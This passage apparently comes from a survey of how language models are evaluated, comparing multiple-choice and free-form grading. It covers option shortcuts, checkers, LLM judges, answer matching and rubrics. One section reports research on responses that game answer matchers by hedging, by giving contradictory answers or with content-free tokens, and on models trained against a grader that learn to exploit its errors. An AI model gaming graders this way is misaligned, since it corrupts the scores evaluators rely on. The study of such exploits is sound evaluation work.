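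Balepur and Rudinger assembled 820 such questions from six commonsense and science datasets and tested 12 models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. A model that owed its high rank on the original datasets to shortcuts should have ranked lower on these questions. No model dropped far, and the two rankings had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.9. They conclude that shortcuts were not the main reason for the models' ranks. However, the rankings would also match if shortcuts had raised every model's original score by about the same amount. The models are also old, and they did not reason at length before answering.

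The fine-tuning results do set a lower bound, but on a property of the test. If one classifier reaches 83% without the questions, the best possible classifier must do at least as well, apart from sampling error. For two options in random order, the best achievable accuracy is

best accuracy = ½ (1 + TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the lists in which the first option is correct and those in which the second is. It is 0 if the two kinds of list look the same and 1 if they never overlap. An accuracy of 83% on TruthfulQA v2 implies a TV of at least 0.66.

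A high choice-only score means that ordinary scores on the same test have more than one possible explanation, and further tests are needed to distinguish between them. Suppose a model scores 80% with the questions and 40% without them. The 40-point difference doesn't measure its knowledge, because the model may be able to answer all of the 80% properly, including the questions it could also have guessed from the options.

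### Reasoning before and after the options appear

Raman and colleagues tested models that do see the question. They ran 27 models, including OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks and compared five presentations:

- the options without the question
- the question and options together, followed by reasoning
- the question alone, with a free-form answer
- the question alone for the reasoning, then the options for a single-token choice
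- versions in which "none of the above" replaced one of the options

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they gave free-form answers. The gap was larger for reasoning models. These figures cover only questions whose free-form answers a program could grade.

Some gap is inevitable, because a model can guess when it has options. Raman and colleagues therefore define exploitation as

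E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k,

where A_MC is accuracy with the options, A_FT is accuracy in free text and k is the number of options. This is the gain over a model that answers what it can in free text and guesses the rest. With four options, a model that scores 50% in free text would reach 62.5% by guessing, so if it actually scores 90%, E is 27.5 points. Nearly every model in the study did better than guessing could explain.

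Another innocent explanation is that a model calculates a slightly wrong answer and picks the closest option. This happened in about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with the options. It was far more common in some other models, such as Gemma 3 12B, at 86%.

The order matters because a model that sees the options before it reasons can use them to find the answer. Suppose a question asks which number x satisfies x³ + x = 30 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model can try each option and find that 3 works, without knowing how to solve the equation. It can also use the options to rule out answers or catch a mistake. A model that must finish reasoning before it sees the options, and then choose with a single token, has little opportunity to do any of this. It mostly selects the answer it has already reached, so Raman and colleagues consider multiple choice a good proxy for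 free-form performance under that condition.

They tested this by comparing the two orders after subtracting the score each model could get from the options alone. All but one of the models they could test still did better when they saw the options early. But most reasoning models can't answer with a single token, so when the options appear later, they reason again and can exploit them then. Only the Qwen3 models allowed a clean comparison, because the tester could switch off their reasoning for the second step.

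The 30-to-40-point gap may also include grading errors. The grading program required a number to match the correct answer at whatever precision the model gave, so it marked a long decimal wrong for a small rounding difference. A model choosing from a list would not lose marks for that. Testing candidate answers is also a real skill, even if people who ask a chatbot a question rarely supply candidates.

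### Remedies that keep the options

Replacing one option can fix some flawed items. One item asks which of four things best demonstrates an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options, correctly chose the car engine by picking the one thing that doesn't belong in a kitchen. After Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the car engine with a gas stove, it chose the glass bottle, which is wrong. However, this fixes only one clue in one item, and a large benchmark may have thousands.

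Eliminating bad options is no longer a reliable strategy if the correct answer is sometimes missing. Raman and colleagues added "none of the above" to every item and made it correct in one item out of k. When the models saw only the options, the reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.6 to 5.3 points. The reasoning models also chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time, apparently because they treated the items as trick questions. When reasoning models worked on the question before seeing options that included "none of the above", most scored 2 to 15 points lower than on ordinary multiple choice.

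The "none" option also changes what the test measures. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, removed the correct answer from two in five questions about long passages and added a "none" option to every question. Eleven models chose a wrong answer for 10% to 56% of the questions with no correct answer. They also chose "none" for 9% to 27% of the questions that had one. A lower score may therefore reflect too much caution as well as too little knowledge.

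Adding answer options reduces lucky guesses, but it makes shortcuts less effective only if the new options are hard to rule out. Raman and colleagues found that most models without task-specific training gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, after adjusting for chance, though the two Mistral models gained more. Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned model also gained more, presumably because it had learned what the added distractors look like. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that models with near-perfect scores on short lists often did worse with 100 options. Tests that controlled for prompt length suggest the main difficulty was telling similar options apart.

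Eltahir and colleagues make option lists harder without writing new options. They take several questions about the same passage, pool all their options, and have the model match each question to an answer, using no option twice. For N questions and M options, random matching gets every question right with probability (M − N)! / M!. With five four-option questions, this is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 when guessing each question separately. On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 70.4% to 46.7%.

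When Eltahir and colleagues filled the pool with answers from unrelated groups, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as in ordinary multiple choice, so the longer list was not itself the problem. But pooling did not make the models depend more on the passage. Without the passage, they lost 56% of their accuracy in ordinary multiple choice and 49% with pooled options.

**Judging options separately.** The tester can also show the question with one option at a time and give credit only if the model accepts the right option and rejects all the others. The model then can't look for the odd one out, though it may still notice strange wording within an option. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% this way on a set of difficult mathematics problems, close to the 52% it scored when it wrote its own answers. But the two methods often gave different results on the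 same problem. Agreement with the true grades of the written answers, measured by Scott's π (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.43 for separate judgments and 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice.

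## Can free-form answers be graded as reliably as labels?

A program can grade a label by checking whether it matches the correct one. Free text needs a grader that can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, and the grader's mistakes affect the score. Recent language models make few mistakes when grading short answers with one correct meaning, if they have a reference answer to compare with. Their grades match human grades less closely on essays, advice and other tasks that have many good answers.

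### Ways of grading free text

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the reference answer. This works for whole numbers and other answers with one usual written form. But it rejects "the FBI" if the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026).

Overlap metrics give partial credit for shared words. One of them, token F1, applies the F1 formula to the words that an answer and its reference have in common. If the reference is "the drug lowers blood pressure", the wrong answer "the drug raises blood pressure" shares four of its five words and scores 0.8. The correct answer "FBI" scores 0 against the reference "Federal Bureau of Investigation" because they share no words. These metrics are most useful when a correct answer has to reuse the reference's words, as when the task is to copy a phrase from a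 passage.

A poor metric can also distort later decisions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) used several metrics to choose among four ways of estimating a model's confidence. The model's own stated confidence did best under human grading, but a recalibrated version did best under both exact match and token F1 on 193 pilot answers.

For mathematics, a rule-based checker extracts the final answer, puts it in a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference, so that "1/2" can match "0.5". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers. Such rules have trouble with units, for instance, and may not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

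Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote nearly 5,000 reference answers without changing their meaning. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify, a widely used library, under its default settings, and even a full stop after the answer could cause a failure. Another checker tolerated a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one once the reference reached 10,000. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the rates don't show how many real answers each checker would misgrade, but two laboratories using different checkers could get different scores from the same answers.

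Rules work better when the possible answers are known in advance. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) found that simple pattern matching beat fine-tuned classifiers at assigning written replies to questionnaire options.

Running code against tests allows for any correct solution, but it also accepts wrong programs if the tests cover too few cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers. In one, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered pass rates by up to 19% to 29%. In another, an automated search found an incorrect patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Tests also miss much of what makes code usable. The blog post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites a finding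 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that software projects would not adopt many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

The remaining methods use a language model as the grader. An LLM judge gets the question and the response, and either grades the response as right or wrong or scores its quality. In answer matching, the grader also gets a reference answer and checks only whether the two answers mean the same thing. With a rubric, the grader checks the response against a list of criteria, such as the points a legal opinion should cover.

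| Method | Suitable tasks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whole numbers, fixed names | Rejects other wordings |
| Overlap metrics | Phrases copied from a passage | Rewards wrong answers with similar words |
| Rule-based equivalence | Mathematics | Rejects unusual formats |
| Execution | Code | Accepts programs that fail in untested cases |
| Answer matching | Short answers with one correct meaning | Puts the grader's own beliefs above the reference |
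| LLM judge | Open-ended writing, or answers that are easy to verify | Accepts plausible wrong answers |
| Rubric | Advice, essays, legal and medical tasks | Credits criteria that the response does not meet |

### Measuring agreement with Scott's π

To compare grading methods, a researcher needs to know how often each one agrees with the true grades. This percentage can mislead, just as accuracy does when one label is rare. If 70 of 100 responses are correct, a useless grader that marks every response correct will agree with the true grades 70% of the time.

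Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the observed agreement. If the two sets of grades mark shares p and q of the responses correct, and m is the average of p and q, the chance agreement is

P_e = m² + (1 − m)².

For the useless grader, m is (0.70 + 1) / 2 = 0.85 and P_e is 0.745, so π = (0.70 − 0.745) / 0.255 = −0.18. A better grader might mark 70 of the 100 responses correct, the same number as the true grades, and agree with those grades on 90 responses. Then m is 0.70, P_e is 0.58, and π = (0.90 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

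Many other studies report Cohen's κ, which calculates chance agreement as P_e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the shares of answers that the two graders mark correct. The useless grader's κ is 0, while its π is −0.18. Chandak and colleagues prefer π because, for the same raw agreement, κ can rise as the share of answers a grader marks correct moves further from the true share.

### Multiple choice, judges and matchers on MATH

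Chandak and colleagues also included cloze scoring, judges and matchers in their test of Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that also exists in a multiple-choice version. They used Math-Verify to determine the true grades for the model's written answers.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
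| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

Having the reference answer mattered more than the grader's size. Without the reference, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 did much worse than a 1.7-billion-parameter matcher. A judge without the reference has to work out whether an answer is right, which can be nearly as hard as solving the problem. A matcher only has to compare the answer with the reference, so it can grade problems it could not solve.

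The three lowest agreement figures show that the model succeeded on different problems when it had options than when it had to write. They don't measure grading errors, because a program can reliably tell whether the model chose option B. In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the true grades, the model chose the right option but wrote a wrong answer. Some of the disagreement may also be chance, because even two written attempts by the same model would not succeed on exactly the same problems.

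Math-Verify doesn't always grade correctly, given what Xin found about how it treats punctuation. But if it had rejected many correct answers here, a competent matcher would have accepted them, and the agreement would have been below 0.97.

### The comparison with human graders

Rules can't grade most answers in ordinary language, so Chandak and colleagues graded answers to two benchmarks by hand. For MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, they had DeepSeek-V3 rate how well each question could be answered without its options, and about 5,500 passed. They drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and gave a different 200 to each of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, all four models answered every question, giving 792 responses.

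Two of the researchers independently compared each response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question and its four responses. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. The analysis included only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that met both criteria.

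On these questions, the best matchers, which compare an answer with a reference, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B came close. LLM judges without the reference agreed less with human grading, and multiple choice agreed least. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were judges, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

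The people and the matchers both compared responses with references, so the experiment shows that models can do this about as well as people can, but it doesn't test whether the references are right. The matching rule was also lenient in places, allowing a response to contain more than the reference and accepting numbers within 1% of the correct value. If the answer to a counting question were 201, a response of 200 would pass, even though a good distractor would test for exactly that off-by-one error.

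Newer studies also find high agreement on short answers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 was the matcher for exam questions and agreed with a rule-based checker on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. All the correct answers were whole numbers, and the rules could find an answer in only 74% of the responses, so the comparison leaves out the messier ones. In *DocScope* (2026), which used questions about long documents, each matcher agreed with people on more than 96% of 150 answers, with κ above 0.91. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), three matchers from different companies all agreed on 94.7% of 850 answers, and the chatbots' overall accuracy ranged from 70.2% to 71.1% depending on the matcher.

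Longer replies leave more room for grading errors. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) compared an automated grader with two people on a random sample of responses from a benchmark of long-term memory. The grader agreed with each person (κ = 0.81 and 0.75) about as well as the two people agreed with each other (κ = 0.79), but people were stricter than the grader in six of the seven disagreements. The grader also accepted five responses to one question in which the tested model reported finding nothing relevant and then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer.

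### Changes in rankings and cost

Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models by multiple choice and by answer matching, and several models' positions changed significantly, so the choice of format can matter even when a test is used only to rank models. Under answer matching, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that these three rose because they were optimised for chat, but they did not test this explanation.

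Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points across models when they had to give free-form answers, and the best model scored about 60%. With 126 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so small changes in rank are weak evidence of a real difference between models. The choice of matcher mattered less than the choice of format. Rankings did not differ significantly between DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B as matchers, and none of the three seemed to favour its own answers.

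Answer matching requires a second model, but testing the 17 models this way cost about the same as multiple choice with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and less with Llama 4 Scout. Most of the expense comes from the tested model's output, and comparing a finished response with a reference added little. All 17 models wrote longer responses when they saw options. Typically, a model first tried to solve the problem as if there were no options. If its result was not on the list, it tried again or went through the options one by one.

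This comparison applies to models that write out their reasoning. First-token scoring and cloze scoring need no written response, so they still take much less compute.

### What the filter removed

The high agreement applies only to questions that passed the filters. The automatic filter removed more than half of MMLU-Pro, and the human graders then rejected 38% of the sample. If the sample is representative, just over a quarter of the benchmark is suitable for answer matching as written. Filtering removed 36% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond.

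The filters also changed the mix of subjects. Law, psychology and history lost many questions, while science and engineering kept more because their questions often have a single numerical answer. These answers are also the easiest to match, so agreement would probably have been lower on the original mix. A score on the filtered set measures somewhat different knowledge from a score on the full benchmark.

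Testers can recover some of the lost questions by rewriting them or listing several reference answers. Chandak and colleagues recommend writing new questions with short, indisputable answers, which makes grading reliable but limits what the test can ask. They expect such questions to be easier to write than good distractors.

### Can a response mislead the matcher?

In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could earn credit by being vague or by giving several answers at once, which Chandak and colleagues had not tested. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond normally, and then in three manipulated ways: at greater length, with several possible answers when unsure, or with the correct answer first and a contradictory one later. Four models graded the responses.

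The manipulations generally lowered scores. On GPQA-Diamond, with a yes-or-no matcher, hedging between answers turned a wrong mark into a right one for at most 9.4% of questions in any condition. With a matcher that could give partial credit, hedging raised the score for 13% to 49% of questions, counting even small increases. This favours right-or-wrong grading. Scores also depended on which model was the matcher. Gemma 2 2B gave much higher marks than the others and marked every response correct on some subsets.

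These attacks were mild, since Khatore and colleagues used the same instructions for every question and did not search for wording that would work best on a particular matcher. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some models, even with a reference answer, accept responses that have no real content, though the strongest models tested did so far less often. The danger grows if developers train a model on a grader's verdicts, because the model can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning made some graders more accurate but also easier to exploit in this way. A matcher that works well on ordinary responses may therefore fail on responses from a model trained against it.

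### When the matcher disagrees with the reference

A matcher is supposed to compare the response with the reference, even if it would judge the reference to be wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether matchers do this by replacing correct references with false ones, so that a response counted as correct if it agreed with the false reference and wrong if it agreed with the original.

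When random answers replaced the correct references on SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected responses that plainly matched the reference it was given. With plausible false answers as references, accuracy fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. The drop nearly disappeared when the false reference was the answer the grader itself would have given, which suggests that the graders could do the task but relied more on their own knowledge than on the reference.

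Lee and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation, but their results for reasoning models are more encouraging. On SciQ, GPT-5's score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% in the random condition. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points, while its reasoning version lost 13.8. But GPT-4o's loss grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points when it was prompted to reason first.

Benchmarks do not normally contain deliberately false references, so these losses are far larger than a tester should expect. But the same conflict can occur when a fact has changed since the matcher was trained, or when the matcher has learned a common misconception. The matcher may then reject a correct answer, or accept a wrong one because the tested model makes the same mistake.

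### Tasks without a single reference answer

Answer matching is unsuitable for translation and summarisation because two good responses can differ in content as well as wording. It can also be unsuitable for tasks with precise requirements. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, a correct response may look nothing like the reference answer, but a program can check for the cycle.

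For advice and essays, a rubric divides one broad judgment into smaller ones, but the results are usually less reliable than for answer matching. *LexRubric* (2026) compared Qwen3.6-27B with three legal experts applying the same rubrics to open-ended legal tasks. The model's judgments matched the experts' on 79.4% of items on average (κ = 0.59). Agreement was higher in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), where GPT-OSS-20B matched human verdicts on 89.3% of 664 items (κ = 0.76).

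Partial credit is harder to award than a pass or fail. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that models graded well with two categories but less well with three or five, often marking irrelevant answers as partially correct. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared an AI grader's marks with human marks on handwritten university exams. The marks matched exactly for 65% of written answers and 59% of answers that required an evaluation. Each figure is based on only 80 marks, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but both are far below the agreement on short factual answers.

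The rubric can be wrong as well as the grader, and a more accurate grader would not correct a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, while models trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9.

Average scores are more stable than individual grades. *LexRubric* obtained similar rankings of 18 models from four graders. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three LLM judges ranked 32 models almost identically (correlation 0.99), but their scores for individual responses correlated at only 0.72. Averaging over many responses tends to cancel random errors but not a preference that all the judges share. The study attributes part of the agreement to surface features of the responses that influenced all three judges.

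Agreement among LLM judges is weak evidence that their grades are correct. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made LLM judges agree more with one another but not more with people. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Adding judges is a poor substitute for checking a sample of their grades by hand.

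## How far do scores and rankings move when the options are removed?

Models typically score 15 to 25 percentage points lower when they answer the same questions without options. In one recent comparison, all six models kept the same rank, but in another, the model ranked fourth with options came first without them.

### Five comparisons of the same questions

*Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen, 2024) was an early attempt to replace multiple choice on a large scale. It used GPT-4 to select questions that still made sense without their options, keeping 23,839 of 41,955 from nine datasets. GPT-4 also graded the free-form answers against the reference answers. When the options were removed, five models of that time lost about 25 points on average, and the top two changed places. Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 by 90.3% to 88.7% with options and trailed it by 57.9% to 61.3% without them.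 Because the grader was another version of GPT-4, the swap is weaker evidence than it would be with a neutral grader.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, published in May 2026, removing the options lowered scores but did not change the rankings. On one day in April, the researchers gave six chatbots with web search up to 150 five-option questions about BBC reports in six languages, and then the same questions without options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three graders marked the answers. GPT-4o mini lost 22 points, Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11, but the order of the six models stayed the same under every grader. With up to 150 questions per model, each open score has a standard error of three to four points, so the exact match in rankings may be partly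 due to luck.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, removed the options from GPQA-Diamond and had a panel of five language models grade the answers. The mean accuracy of 11 models fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's from 91% to 77%. Chen wanted to know how often every model fails on the same question, because no system that picks among the models' answers can get that question right. This happened on 10 of 79 questions without the options and never with them.

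Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested the largest set of models, 23, on the medical benchmark *EHRNote-ChatQA*. Each test is a series of linked five-option questions about a patient's hospital discharge summaries. The models answered all 8,036 questions with options and 1,643 of them without. GPT-5.4 graded the free-form answers using the patient's notes and a reference answer, and could award half marks. Every model scored lower without options, but scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.948.

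*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,080 four-option questions, each with an open version, about recordings that last from ten minutes to over two hours. A panel of language models graded the open answers against a rubric that gave credit for facts and, where relevant, for when events happen. The paper compares the two formats in detail for five commercial models.

### How much of the drop is guessing?

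Part of the drop comes from losing the chance to guess. The earlier formula for blind guessing predicts a model's multiple-choice accuracy from its open accuracy F and the number of options k:

A_MC = F + (1 − F) / k.

The last column of the table applies this formula to the open scores.

| Study | Models | Options | Multiple choice | Open | Open score plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myrzakhan and colleagues | 5 | 2 to 5 | 82.5% | 56.8% | – |
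| News chatbots | 6 | 5 | 86.9% | 70.2–71.1% | 76–77% |
| Chen, mean | 11 | 4 | 66% | 51% | 63% |
| Chen, best model | 1 | 4 | 91% | 77% | 83% |
| Kim and colleagues | 23 | 5 | 81.4% | 60.7% | 69% |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 | 4 | 68.6% | 47.6% | 61% |

(The estimates for the last two studies are rough, because their open scores include partial credit.)

Guessing could account for about 12 of the 15 points that Chen's models lost on average, but only about 6 of the 16 points that the news chatbots lost. It could also explain most of Chen's result about shared failures. If 11 models guess independently on a four-option question that none of them can answer, the chance that all 11 miss is 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. With ten such questions, the chance of even one shared failure is below 50%.

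When the researchers turned off web search, the news chatbots they tested still answered 51% to 61% of the five-option questions correctly, although the events had happened after their training. Blind guessing would give 20%. Background knowledge must have helped them reject implausible options, which a chatbot can't do when it has to supply a figure or a quotation itself.

### How a high correlation can coexist with a large drop

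As with the students' exams, a high correlation means that the same models do well in both formats, not that they get similar scores. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% with options, and 60%, 50% and 40% without them. The correlation is 1, although every model has lost 30 points.

Blind guessing also leaves the ranking unchanged on average, but it raises weaker models' scores more. With five options, a model that scores 80% on open generation is expected to score 84% on multiple choice, and one that scores 20% is expected to score 36%. The news results fit this pattern to some extent, since the weakest chatbot's score fell the most when the options were removed.

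The correlation also depends on how much the models differ in ability. With options, the scores of Kim and colleagues' models ranged from 43.3% to 97.9%, and almost any reasonable test would rank the best of these models above the worst. Among the 13 models that scored above 85%, the correlation between formats works out to only 0.66. (It is 0.77 without Ministral 3 14B, which often returned an empty reply to the first question in a series.)

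In that group, multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to which model writes better answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 92.0% with options and 61.9% without them, while Ministral 3 8B scored 91.1% and 76.9%. The multiple-choice scores would be almost no help to a hospital choosing between the two, even though the correlation across all 23 models is close to 1. Developers usually compare models of similar ability, so the lower correlation within the group is often the relevant one.

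Rankings also changed among the strong models in *LongAudioSpan*. With options, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus led at 74.6% and Gemini 3 Flash came fourth at 66.3%. On the open questions, Gemini 3 Flash came first at 54.6%, ahead of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus at 50.8%. Gemini 3 Flash's advantage came largely from timing. It placed events about as accurately in the longest recordings as in the shortest, while the other models became less accurate as the recordings got longer. Chandak and colleagues' rankings on science and general knowledge also changed significantly.

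### Recognising an answer and producing it

Averages don't show whether a model succeeds on the same questions in both formats. Huang and colleagues checked this for each of their five models on every question. They counted an open answer as a pass if it earned at least 80% of the available credit and as a fail if it earned at most 20%.

| | Passed in the open | Failed in the open |
|---|---|---|
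| Right in multiple choice | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong in multiple choice | 6% | 15% |

The remaining 39% of the open answers earned partial credit. Among the others, the open answer passed in 21 of the 40 cases where the model had picked the right option, and in 6 of the 21 where it had picked a wrong one.

Lucky guesses explain only some of the correct answers that models gave in multiple choice but not in open generation. When the open-ended answer clearly failed, the multiple-choice answer was still correct in 19 of every 34 cases (56%), compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing.

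Multiple choice looks little more informative when the partial answers are included. Open answers earned 53.8% of the credit on average when the model had picked the right option, and 34.1% when it had not. A randomly drawn answer from the first group scores higher than one from the second about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

One question shows how options can help. It asks when the first customer testimonial begins in a recording of about ten and a half minutes, with the options 08:24, 09:10, 08:12 and 06:42. All five models correctly chose 08:12. Without the options, they answered 04:55, 08:44, 01:14, 08:31 and 05:28. Two quoted the sentence that opens the testimonial, so they had found the right event but gave the wrong time.

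The models can't have reached the right option by working out a time and picking the closest one, because 08:12 was not the closest option to any of their five answers. More likely, they used the options as specific moments to check. Huang and colleagues chose this question as a clear example, but their wider results fit the same explanation. On questions about when something happens, the models' open scores were 53% of their multiple-choice scores. On questions that asked them to count events, they did badly in both formats, and the options helped little.

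### When an option misleads

In the 6% of cases where a model passed only the open-ended version, the options seem to have hurt its performance. On one summarization question, all five models gave the right answer in their own words. When given options, none chose it, and four picked a more dramatic distractor. A distractor can therefore draw a model away from an answer it would otherwise give. The instructions may also have contributed, because the multiple-choice prompt required only a letter while the open-ended prompt encouraged analysis.

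The problem is clearer in arithmetic, because a reader can check the working. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 or earlier on 300 grade-school mathematics problems. The multiple-choice version had four numbers and a fifth option, "Something else". People judged the reasoning in the replies separately from the final choice.

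Llama 3.2 1B solved 48.0% of the problems when it gave a short answer but chose the right option for only 11.7% in the multiple-choice format, which is below chance. Its reasoning in the multiple-choice replies was correct for 47.0% of the problems, so it failed to choose the right option for most of the problems it had reasoned through correctly. GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 81.0% and chose correctly on 69.7%. Some models made decimal or unit errors when they matched their result to an option. Others did not choose "Something else" and kept recalculating until they reached a number on the list.

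In the same experiment, the options also helped models choose the right answer despite faulty reasoning. A model that made a small calculation error could still pick the nearest number, and some models guessed correctly before giving faulty reasoning. Whether the options raised or lowered scores depended on how the list was designed. When "Something else" was never the right answer, GPT-3.5 scored 83.7%, above its short-answer score of 79.6%. When "Something else" was always right, it scored 16.7%.

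Kim and colleagues found a milder reversal when they asked models which sections of a patient's notes supported an answer. Three of the 23 models scored higher without options. In the multiple-choice version, one type of distractor listed all the right sections plus some irrelevant ones. A model that chose it got no marks, but would have got half marks for giving the same answer in free text.

### The choice of questions and grader

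The size of the drop depends heavily on which questions are included. In *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 74.8% on MMLU and from 91.0% to 24.4% on HellaSwag when the options were removed. Myrzakhan and colleagues left HellaSwag out of their final leaderboard because a good continuation of a passage need not resemble the one in the answer key. Without HellaSwag, the average drop for the five models shrinks from 25.8 to 22.1 points.

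Some of the ten GPQA-Diamond questions that all of Chen's models got wrong may have a similar flaw, since Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than a third of that benchmark. Strict selection removes such questions, but it also favours questions with short factual answers, on which the two formats are most likely to agree. The news questions already had answers of this kind, since each asked for a specific detail such as a name, a place or a figure.

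The grading rule can matter as much as the format. Under Kim and colleagues' half-mark system, Qwen3-30B's score for answers about patients fell from 92.8% to 71.2% when the options were removed. Under their stricter rule, which counts a question only if both the answer and its supporting sections are fully correct, the same model's score fell from 66.9% to 14.7%. Both results are valid, but the second drop reflects a higher standard for written answers as well as the loss of the options.

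### Training a model on several formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether training models on several formats makes them less dependent on the format. Four language models screened questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and kept 11,842 that could work in other formats. The models then rewrote each question as a true/false statement, a fill-in-the-blank question and an open question, and produced three wordings for every format. A tested model got credit for a format if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. Three language models graded the open and fill-in-the-blank answers by majority vote.

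Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GLM4-9B in several ways. The table shows its accuracy in two of the four formats, the gap between them, and the share of questions it solved in all four.

| Training | Multiple choice | Open | Gap (pp) | Solved in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 21.1 | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 26.6 | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all formats, chosen at random | 51.6% | 30.7% | 20.9 | 17.0% |
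| 30% of questions in all formats, chosen for inconsistency | 51.1% | 30.7% | 20.4 | 17.8% |
| All questions in all formats | 52.7% | 34.2% | 18.4 | 19.6% |

Training on every format narrowed the accuracy gap between multiple choice and open answers by only 2.7 points, because accuracy rose in both. Partial versions of this training barely changed the gap. Training on multiple choice alone widened it by 5.5 points, because the model got better at choosing options but not at writing answers.

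The three middle rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same number of training examples. Compared with training on multiple choice alone, including other formats raised open-generation accuracy by about 4 points and lowered multiple-choice accuracy by about 2. The last row used roughly twice as many examples, so part of its advantage may come from the extra training.

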